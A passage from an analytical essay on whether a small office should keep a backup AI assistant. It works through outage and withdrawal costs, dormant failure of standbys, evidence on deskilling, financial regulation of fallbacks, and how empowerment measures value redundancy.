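| Half of A's losses also take out B | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| A replacement takes 10 days to set up | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A replacement takes 250 days to set up | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| B is worth only 30 a day | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Nobody can do the work by hand any more | 150 | 180 | 330 |

For two equally reliable channels that seldom fail, the correlation between their failures is close to the beta factor, so the third row has a correlation of about 0.5. Correlation scales down the whole value of B, which falls to zero when the correlation is 1. But the correlation may differ by cause of failure. If A and B never break down together but any government order would stop both, B is worth 100. If every outage affects both but an order would stop only one, B is worth 120.

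The rebuilding time affects only the withdrawal term, but it can make that term most of the total. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, lists what a regulated institution must do before it can even test a new provider's model, including security assessment, due diligence, data agreements and access controls. For a bank, 60 days may be too short. A small office could sign up for B in an afternoon and would spend most of its ten days moving templates and learning how the tool behaves.

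Advance notice protects an office in much the same way as a fallback. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, or about 54 working days. If every withdrawal came with that much warning, an office that began rebuilding at once would be without a good assistant for only six days, and the withdrawal term would fall from 120 to 12. Most of B's value as protection against withdrawal comes from withdrawals without notice, like the one in June 2026.

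### Moving the work in time

These figures assume the office moves to B instantly. A slower changeover would recover less of the 100 units, especially if the downtime came as many short outages.

A fallback is also of limited use if it doesn't receive the work in progress. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated failures of one AI provider in the middle of a conversation and sent the next message to another provider. They planted facts, such as an invented name, early in each conversation and asked about them after the switch. The second model answered correctly in 99.2% of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, but almost never when it received only the latest message. The user got a prompt reply either way.

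The test itself partly creates the contrast, since a model can't recall a name that isn't in the request it receives. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells this kind of routing software, call the stripped-down version the industry standard. But by their own description, the popular routing tool LiteLLM forwards the identical request, and in the usual format a request already contains the whole conversation. The finding applies better to people who use an assistant through its website, because their past conversations are stored in the provider's account. An outage of A can cut them off from half-finished work as well as from the assistant.

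Pandey and Singh also found that a fallback can fail when too many users switch to it at once. With 100 conversations running at the same time, programs that retried at fixed intervals constantly exceeded the second provider's usage limit, and none got through. Making each program wait longer after every failure, by a partly random amount, fixed this. An office that keeps B on its cheapest plan should check whether the plan's limits would allow a full day's work.

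### Preference for flexibility

The break-even calculation requires a list of what could go wrong, with a probability for each item. Kreps (1979) showed in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* that someone can coherently give something up to keep options open without having such a list.

Kreps considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone who knows exactly what they will want should value a set by its best member, so if they prefer A to B, having both is worth the same as having A alone. Kreps instead studied people who consider a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and who may strictly prefer having both A and B to having either alone.

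Given one more condition, Kreps proved that these people behave as if they had several future situations in mind:

worth of a set = sum, over situations, of the worth of its best option in that situation

The extra condition is that if adding some options to a set brings no gain, adding them to a larger set that contains it brings none either. The office fits this pattern. With the situations "A works" and "A is down", having only A is worth 99 a day, and having both is worth 99.6. The formula has the same form as E[max(A, B)].

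Because each term combines how likely a situation is with how much is at stake in it, the preferences alone don't reveal the probabilities. Different lists of situations can also fit the same preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed this second ambiguity by letting people choose among a richer collection of sets. They note that Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. This reading suits the office well, since few customers would have listed a Friday-evening letter from the Commerce Department among the situations they might face.

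The theorem makes it reasonable to want B even when no one can name the event that would make B necessary. It doesn't determine how much to spend on B. It also assumes that an extra option never does harm, which ignores the cost of keeping one.

### Risk aversion and ruinous losses

So far a unit lost on a bad day has counted the same as a unit earned on a good one. That is reasonable when losses are small compared with what the office has in the bank.

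*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives the example of a merchant with $100,000 who sends out a ship. If it arrives, the merchant gains $4,000. There is a 5% chance that it sinks, and replacing it costs $30,000. An insurer offers full cover, including the lost profit, for $1,800. The expected payout is 5% of $34,000, or $1,700, so buying the cover lowers the merchant's average gain from $2,300 to $2,200.

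If every monthly voyage risks the same proportion of the merchant's wealth, however, that wealth grows by about 1.9% a month without insurance and 2.2% with it, because each sinking takes 30% of the wealth built up so far. The merchant would gain from insuring at any price up to about $2,040. A merchant with $1 million facing the same dollar amounts would do slightly better without the policy. Peters and Adamou offer this growth-rate explanation as an alternative to the usual theory, in which an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. For this example the arithmetic is the same as in Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 version of that theory, so both explanations give the same advice.

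For the office, suppose rent and wages come to 70 a day and savings are 2,000. If A is withdrawn and the staff work by hand, the office loses 50 a day and runs out of money after 40 days, before its new assistant is ready. With B it loses 10 a day, so it has spent 600 when the new assistant is ready after 60 days. If the business is worth one year's normal surplus, which is 30 × 250 = 7,500, then having B when A is withdrawn saves the owners 8,900, which is the value of the business plus 1,400 of their savings. With a 5% chance each year that A is withdrawn, B is worth 445 a year, nearly four times the 120 in the simple calculation.

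Greater caution doesn't always make a fallback more attractive, because the fallback may fail too. In *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987) give an example in which a loss has a 20% chance of happening. When the insurer always paid, more risk-averse buyers bought more cover, from 52% of the loss up to 95%. When the insurer refused one claim in ten, cover rose with risk aversion to about 77% and then fell. The worst outcome was now to pay the premium and still bear the loss, and the most risk-averse buyers gave that outcome the most weight.

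Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against making too much of this, because it required implausibly high risk aversion and rates of refused claims. A one-in-ten failure rate is more plausible for a fallback that nobody has used for a year, but their point about risk aversion still applies. Uncertainty about the failure rate has a similar effect. Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, showed that people who dislike unknown probabilities buy less insurance when they can't tell how likely it is to pay.

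### The case for doing without B

Upkeep is the most common reason to cancel B. Suppose the subscription costs 100 units a year and someone spends two days a year updating B's templates and checking that it still works. At 100 units a day, the total is 300 and B fails the test, but if half a day is enough, the total falls to 150 and B passes. The fee may well be the smaller part of the cost. Using a second provider also gives another company the clients' documents. Hudson notes that a bank's fallback would need its own operational, security, legal and risk reviews.

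A cheaper arrangement can be a better choice than B even when B is worth its cost. Suppose the office spends 60 a year to keep an open account with B and a folder of portable templates. This doesn't help in short outages, but it cuts the rebuilding time from 60 days to 10, which is worth 0.05 × 50 × 40 = 100. The net gain is 40. If keeping B fully ready costs 200, the net gain is only 20.

A wide gap in capability is a more serious objection to keeping B. B can't produce 768 of the 1,024 results that A can, so it is worth nothing to a client who needs one of those 768. The figure of 60 a day averages jobs that B does well with jobs that it can't do. Some work is also all or nothing. For example, a contract with a third of its clauses mistranslated can be worse than no translation.

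If A improves until it earns 1,000 a day, while B and manual work stay as they are, B is still worth 220 a year but replaces only 6% of a lost day's earnings instead of 60%. Even that 6% depends on clients still ordering the simpler jobs. If A has made something better so cheap that nobody wants the old product, B's value falls towards zero. An office in that position would be better protected by a stronger rival assistant, longer deadlines or a limit on how much work it accepts that only A can do. The objection probably applies more to manual work than to a second leading assistant, since the gap between people and assistants is usually wider than the gap between two good assistants.

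Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposes measuring the gap between a model and its fallback using public test results for 288 models. The method rates the models through head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, for each of 24 kinds of work, then averages these into ratings for areas of banking. The average model scores 50, and one standard deviation is 10 points. For each model in use, the candidate fallbacks are the next-best models from a different provider within an acceptable gap. Hudson treats a fallback 2 points behind as materially different from one 10 points behind, and suggests including the difference in the bank's tolerance for operational risk. The ratings also show in advance when only one provider's model is good enough for several important uses, which makes that provider a single point of failure.

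However, the ratings record only which model won each comparison, so losing by a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as losing by twenty percentage points. A rating gap of 10 could therefore cost the office very little or nearly everything. Hudson also warns that a good average can hide an unacceptable score on a critical activity, and 17 of the 41 kinds of work in the scheme, including negotiating and coaching, have no public tests. The office would learn more by giving B a week of its ordinary jobs and counting how many of the results it could send to clients.

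## How unused fallbacks stop working

If the office gives B a week of ordinary jobs, it will find out how good B is that week, but two years later it may not know whether B still works. The card that pays for the account may have expired, the employee with the password may have left, or B's provider may have retired the model that the office wrote its templates for. Nobody will have noticed, because A was doing all the work. Engineers call this a *dormant failure*, a fault that disables a standby but stays hidden until someone tests the standby or needs it.

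### How often to test a standby

Suppose a standby fails at a constant rate of *r* times a year, and its owner tests it every *T* years and repairs any fault at once. Straight after a test, the standby works. The chance that it has failed then rises to about r × T just before the next test, so the average over the whole interval is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ r × T / 2

This is a slight overestimate, because a standby that has already failed can't fail again. The exact formula is:

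average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The table assumes that B fails once every two years on average, so *r* is 0.5.

| Time between tests | Approximate unavailability | Exact unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With yearly tests, B would be dead about one time in five when the office needed it. For jobs that either assistant can do, the office could then be without both for about 19 hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if B never decayed. The 19 hours would be lower if the staff could repair B before A came back.

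Frequent tests also take time. In the break-even calculation, B's protection against A's downtime was worth 100 units a year. If a test takes ten minutes and costs 2 units, yearly tests cost 2 units and lose 21 units of protection, a total of 23. Monthly tests cost 24 and lose 2, a total of 26. Testing every three months costs 8 and loses 6, a total of 14, which is close to the minimum. Dormant failure matters much less for protection against withdrawal, because an office that needs B for 60 days can spend the first day reopening the account.

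A test finds only the faults it covers. Logging in to B every month would reveal an expired card but not a template that now produces bad translations. If logging in catches three-fifths of B's failures, the rest still occur at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years of successful logins, there is a 63% chance that B has a fault that logging in can't detect. A better test is to give B a real job and have someone check the result.

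### Why a reliable main channel leaves its backup untested

The office also learns whether B works each time A fails and the staff turn to B. Suppose that they repair B whenever they find it broken, and never test it otherwise. B will be dead the next time they need it if its next failure comes before A's. If A fails *f* times a year on average, the probability of this is:

chance that B is dead when needed = r / (r + f)

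| How often A fails | Chance that B is dead when needed | Times a year that the office finds both down |
|---|---|---|
| 88 times a year | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 3.65 times a year | 12% | 0.44 |
| Once in ten years | 83% | 0.08 |

The more reliable A is, the less likely B is to work when A fails. Improving A is still worthwhile because the office finds both channels down less often, but this benefit is much smaller than the drop in A's own failures. Between the first row and the last, A's failures become about 880 times rarer, while double failures become only six times rarer.

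The first row is also too optimistic about B. If A fails 88 times a year for an hour each time, B gets plenty of use only if the staff switch to it every time, and most people would wait out the hour.

### Human skill as the fallback

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the same problem in operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators to take over when something goes wrong. Operators then have to handle the hardest cases with skills they have not practiced. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they rarely need a person to intervene.

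Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of operators had learned the work by hand before the automation arrived, and that later generations would not have that experience. A fallback that depends on skill can therefore disappear even if nobody forgets anything. If a fifth of the office's staff leave each year, and their replacements never learn to translate by hand, only about a third will have the skill after five years.

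Recent experiments with AI assistants mostly measure what people fail to learn, and over very short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

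The comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems. The AI could help weak participants meet that requirement, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead screened people with a short test before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

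How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had scored similarly at the start. The session lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and pay didn't depend on right answers. The experiments therefore can't show whether months of use would weaken a skill someone already had.

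Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such harm among 1,174 adults in Argentina, who were paid according to how well they did. They diagnosed a business problem from several documents and wrote a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Afterwards, all answered questions without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so a good AI answer could have taught them what to say. Liu and colleagues tested people on new problems, which is closer to what the office would face in an outage.

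For skills that people are still learning, the evidence of harm is somewhat stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete code. All 52 then took a quiz without the assistant. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

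Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the AI. People who handed over the coding entirely finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. People who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. With only 26 AI users across the six groups, each average comes from a handful of people, but the results suggest that a person can use an assistant for a task and still learn how to do it.

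Some of the difference may become more visible within two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of their own code. After 48 hours, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, up from 24% on the day they wrote it. The figure stayed at 4% for students who had worked without AI. Recalling a line is a narrow measure, though, and professional programmers often forget their own code.

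### Doctors who stopped using AI

The most worrying evidence about existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres compared examinations they performed without AI before and after they began using it in some of their work. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

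In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this result as a signal that needs further testing, because the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the AI. Patients or working conditions could have changed between the periods.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

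| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience over roughly a year and a half, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

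Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, doctors recover the lost skill once they have to look for themselves again. That would help a clinic that loses its AI for a year, but it would help little in a short outage, because the doctors would be at their worst on the first day.

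*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but is no worse off because satellite navigation is available. The paper measures disempowerment by whether people's beliefs are accurate and their judgments and actions reflect their own values, and by that measure the navigator is not disempowered. This is reasonable as long as the satellite signal lasts. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or disable the satellites.

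Practising a fallback skill also reduces output. Suppose the office's staff spend one hour a month translating by hand. Over a year that is a day and a half of work, which loses 120 units at 80 units per day. Even if every event that stopped A also stopped B, manual work would earn only 20 units on each of the 5.5 expected days without either, or 110 a year. As insurance alone, the practice would lose slightly more than it earned. It can still be worthwhile if staff use the same hour to check A's translations, since that is how the office would notice that A had got worse.

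### What happened when people lost access

Experiments that remove an AI after 15 minutes are a poor substitute for real outages. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, includes data on real outages among more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. These agents read and edited each reply before sending it, which is closer to asking for hints than to handing over the whole job.

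Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Eleven people took part, and the analysis covers the ten who followed the rules. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer, an English tutor and a DJ. They recorded each moment when they wanted to use a chatbot, and afterwards gave interviews of about an hour.

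Their work slowed down more than they expected. They found web searches laborious, accepted lower standards in their writing and put some tasks off until the study ended. Several were reluctant to burden colleagues by asking for help. One would normally have switched from ChatGPT to Grok before asking a person. Two who did ask people found them more helpful than a chatbot. If many users react this way, human helpers may be a weaker fallback than they seem, because people get out of the habit of asking them.

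One participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would have refused to join if one had been due that week, so the study probably missed some of the most serious failures. It also can't show how common these reactions are, because Oh and colleagues chose people who scored high on a scale of dependence and had no comparison group. Each participant had to write at least five diary entries a day, and the total of 200 is exactly that minimum, so the number of entries doesn't measure how often they missed the chatbots.

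Oh and colleagues attribute the difficulties to people having rearranged their work around instant help, rather than to a loss of skill. The participants were less sure, and all ten reported that chatbots had hindered their learning. The distinction matters for a fallback because office staff who have lost the skill need training, while those who still have it need realistic deadlines and a list of colleagues to call.

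Italy provided a larger test in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Economists used public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied 36,000 GitHub users over the four days on either side of Italy's ChatGPT ban and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban,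 with the largest losses among less experienced programmers.

The two studies differ on who suffered. The longer window seems more informative about output, because software projects take weeks and a few days of data are noisy. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether Italians had got round the ban with other tools and concluded that this made little difference to the results.

The 6.4% loss, far below the 40% that the office loses when it moves from A to B, is an average over all the programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it, the loss per user would have been about 26%. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when its users had years of recent practice at working without it and the tool could do far less than today's assistants. The Italian result is best read as a measure of how much a new convenience helped programmers in 2023.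 A similar ban now would affect people who have relied on AI for several years, including some who have never worked without it.

### When a backup makes people careless

A backup can also change how people treat the main system. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on whether adding guards would make nuclear sites more secure. Guards may shirk if they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks. Each new guard is also another possible insider thief, a form of common-cause failure.

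Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a second person. Suppose one checker misses 10% of the errors in the office's translations. Two equally careful, independent checkers would together miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, together they miss 9%. Two checkers are worse than one only if each misses more than about 32%, over three times as many as before. But the office may have paid a second salary to reduce missed errors from 10% to 9%.

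The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 fits Sagan's concern about risk-taking. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the company's written recommendation to launch relied on the second ring to seal if the first did not. More than three years earlier, NASA had stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup in its list of critical parts. Both rings in one joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

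A good deal of evidence suggests that organisations can prevent shirking, and Sagan did not claim that redundancy never works. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s, where several people deliberately watch the same landing and listen to the same radio channels. The crews trained constantly, partly because so many sailors left each year, and their accident rate was low for such dangerous work. The overlap seems to have worked because people used it every day. Critics respond that a navy at peace can practise more than most organisations can, and that a good safety record may partly be luck.

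A backup is supposed to let people do things that would otherwise be too dangerous. If having one allows an office to accept urgent jobs, the income from those jobs is part of the backup's value. But people usually stay confident in a backup after it stops working, because nothing happens to show them that it has failed. They can then take risks that only a working backup would justify.

### What regulators ask for

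Financial regulators have rules meant to expose fallbacks that exist only on paper. Under the UK regime, which has applied in full since March 2025, a bank or insurer must identify its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the most disruption it could tolerate. It must then show that it can stay within that limit in a "severe but plausible" scenario. A firm whose tolerance for a service is one day can rely on a cold standby that takes half a day to start, but not on finding a new provider in 60 days. Firms must assume that the disruption has happened, so they can't pass by arguing that their provider rarely fails. The break-even calculation for the office lacks this protection, because a manager who is sure that A will never disappear can value B at nearly zero.

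The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. For outside technology services that support critical functions, firms must also document and test *exit plans* for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house. By the dormant-failure formula, a yearly test is enough for a fallback that breaks every twenty years, which would be unavailable about 2.5% of the time. With the same yearly test, an AI fallback that breaks every two years would be unavailable 21% of the time, the figure in the table.

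Shelby points out that AI systems fall within both regimes if they support the services that the rules cover. Shelby argues that firms often cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure without checking whether the humans could do the job, and concludes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The manual path needs staff who practise and remain competent without the AI. Otherwise Shelby would classify the dependency as irreducible, regardless of what the firm has documented.

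Suppose a bank's contact centre had 50 people answering 1,000 queries a day, and an AI assistant now answers 800 of them. If the bank cuts the staff to ten, they can answer only 200 queries a day, however skilled they are. After five days without the assistant, 4,000 queries are waiting. Keeping all 50 people would give up most of the savings from the assistant. A cheaper option is to decide in advance which queries can't wait. If those are 15% of the total, ten people can handle them, provided that the bank can pick them out when the assistant is down.

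Shelby's framework is a proposal with invented examples and no data on how many firms have fallbacks that would fail. Firms will also learn only as much from tests as they want to. A bank that rehearses on a quiet Sunday, with its best staff on duty and a month's warning, will learn little about how it would cope if its model were withdrawn on a Friday evening. Shelby recommends that firms set a limit on wrong answers as well as on downtime, so that they switch to the fallback when a model is badly degraded but still replying.

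Some suppliers serve so many financial firms that regulators want to supervise them directly. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology providers under DORA. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate *critical third parties*, and Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

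Designation lets supervisors examine how a provider prepares for breakdowns and cyberattacks, but it does little about the withdrawal of a service. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 because of an American export order, Anthropic's systems were working, and no European or British supervisor could have lifted the order.

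## What empowerment as channel capacity counts

The office could put a price on B only because it knew what a day's work was worth. Designers of AI assistants often have no such figure, because they don't know what each user is trying to achieve. Some therefore use *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much a person's actions can determine what happens next and doesn't require prices or goals. For an assistant meant to preserve its users' control, it matters whether empowerment falls when a user gives up a fallback.

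### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each answer halves the number of remaining possibilities, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely results takes ten questions, or 10 bits. Identifying one of N equally likely results takes log₂ N bits. *Entropy*, written H, extends this measure to results that are not equally likely, and it is lower when the results are more predictable.

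*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Let X be the position of a light switch, set by a coin toss, and Y the state of the lamp. If the switch always controls the lamp, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch has no effect, it is zero. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

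Mutual information also depends on how people use the switch. If no one ever touches it, the mutual information is zero, even if the wiring is perfect. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce, so a working switch has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone uses it.

### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated a person's or animal's actions as the message and the world as the channel that carries it:

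empowerment = maximum of I(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are *n* actions in sequence, and Sₙ is what the agent perceives after the last of them. The maximum is over every way of choosing the sequence. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general stand-in for more specific measures of success, such as sugar for a bacterium or money for a person, which all give their owners more options. Kiefer (2025) points out in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that the formula combines the variety of outcomes with how well actions control them. A slot machine has varied outcomes but gives its player little empowerment, because the player has little control over which outcome occurs.

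The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. Someone who knows the actions then has no uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state. That is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely:

empowerment in a deterministic world = log₂(number of reachable states)

The survey *Empowerment* by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrates this with a maze of 100 squares. At each step the agent stays put or tries to move in one of four directions, so there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences. Many sequences end on the same square as others. The agent can reach 46 squares (5.52 bits) from the best-placed square, but only 11 (3.46 bits) from the worst.

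### Why researchers have proposed it for assistants

An assistant that tries to guess its user's goal can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped by four heavy blocks that only a robot could move. When the robot tried to infer the person's destination, with every square as a candidate, the person got there in half of the trials. In some failures, the robot had put a block on the destination and then waited for a clue that the person could no longer give. When the robot instead raised the person's empowerment, the person reached the destination every time but took about twice as many steps. Goal inference did better when the robot had a short list of destinations that included the right one.

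*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) develops a version for larger problems. It measures *effective empowerment*, the mutual information that arises from how the person and the assistant currently behave, rather than the maximum the person could achieve. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine et al., 2026) explains the difference with a hiker on a summit, who has high *potential* empowerment because many trails lead down, but whose effective empowerment depends on actually taking different trails. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code.

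Theory partly supports the hope that people with more empowerment can do more of whatever they turn out to want. Ji and colleagues proved that when a world has a finite number of separate states and no kind of goal is more likely than another, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a goal announced later. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds and when some goals are more likely than others. Heitzig and Potham prefer to measure people's chances of attaining many possible goals directly (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026).

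### Why a dominated fallback adds nothing

In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot can open several doors for a person. Opening door D adds nothing to the person's empowerment if door C is already open, because both lead to the same place. This follows from the definition of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single "logical action", however many physical ways there are to perform it.

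In a *nominal model* of the office, where every channel always works, A can produce 1,024 results, which gives the office log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment. B can produce 256 results, but A can already produce all of them, so adding B leaves the office at 10 bits. Manual work adds nothing for the same reason, and neither would a hundred more assistants like B.

Suppose B sometimes returned a different result from the one the staff asked for, but always one that A could produce. Asking B would then be equivalent to choosing at random among requests to A, which doesn't increase capacity.

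Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and suggest that people say yes because they like to be prepared. But in a world where corkscrews never break or go missing, a second corkscrew does not increase empowerment. The measure rises when an agent is prepared for new tasks, but not when it has a spare in case it loses a tool.

The zero depends on what counts as a different state. If the office's records showed which assistant had done each job, and the model included those records, a letter translated by A and the same letter translated by B would be two results. The office would then have 1,280 results, or 10.32 bits. The extra 0.32 bits would be there even if A could never fail, so they have nothing to do with protection. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also had to choose what to count when they trained agents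 in a survival game. They counted only the contents of the agent's inventory, because counting its health would have rewarded the agent for being able to starve itself.

### Adding the outage to the model

Now suppose that A is down 1% of the time and that the staff can tell each morning whether it is working. For an agent that knows what state the world is in, Salge and colleagues take the average of the empowerment in each state, weighted by how likely the state is:

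average empowerment = sum, over states, of (chance of the state × empowerment in that state)

With A alone, the office has 10 bits when A is up. When A is down, the only possible outcome is that no work gets done, so the office has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.90 bits. With B as well, the office has 8 bits when A is down, and the average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98 bits. The table assumes that B and manual work are always available.

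| Channels the office keeps | A never fails | A is down 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 bits | 9.90 bits |
| A and manual work | 10 bits | 9.94 bits |
| A and B | 10 bits | 9.98 bits |
| A, B and manual work | 10 bits | 9.98 bits |

The fallbacks now count, but only slightly. B is worth 0.08 bits, or half that if half of A's outages also disable B. If all of A's outages also disable B, B is again worth nothing.

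An assistant that maximised this average could still reasonably drop B. Suppose A improves until it can produce N results, and the office drops every fallback. The average still rises if 0.99 × log₂ N is more than 9.98, which happens once N reaches 1,083. An increase of less than 6% in the number of results A can produce therefore outweighs the loss of any way to work without A, because the average weighs a small gain on 99 days against a total loss on the hundredth. Risk-averse measures, which give bad states more weight, are meant to prevent this. If withdrawal is counted as well, the office expects 5.5 days a year without A, or 2.2% of its working days, and the required increase is about 13%, to 1,160 results. One new version of an AI model could plausibly bring a gain of that size.

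The logarithm favours the fallback here. B earns 60% as much as A but has 80% as many bits. If the office averaged the number of results instead of the bits, A would need only three more results, 1,027 in all, to make up for losing B.

### When the calculation registers the loss

B adds its full 0.08 bits to the office's empowerment only if four conditions hold:

1. The model of the world includes a state in which A is unavailable.
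2. That state can arise within the number of steps that the calculation covers.
3. The staff can find out that A is unavailable and act differently.
4. The calculation doesn't assume that A will always cooperate.

If only the third condition fails, B still adds a little. If any of the others fails, B adds nothing.

A model of the world contains only the failures that its designer thought of or, if a program learned it from records, the failures in those records. If each day has an independent 1% chance of a full-day outage, there is a 74% chance that 30 days of records contain none. A program that estimated probabilities from how often events occurred in Claude Fable 5's first three days on sale would have put the chance of a government order at zero.

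The designer chooses the number of steps, or *horizon*. In one world that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can push a box, and being near it raises the agent's empowerment. An agent too far away to reach the box within the horizon has the same empowerment as if there were no box. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise criticises empowerment for missing important information about control that is not local to the agent.

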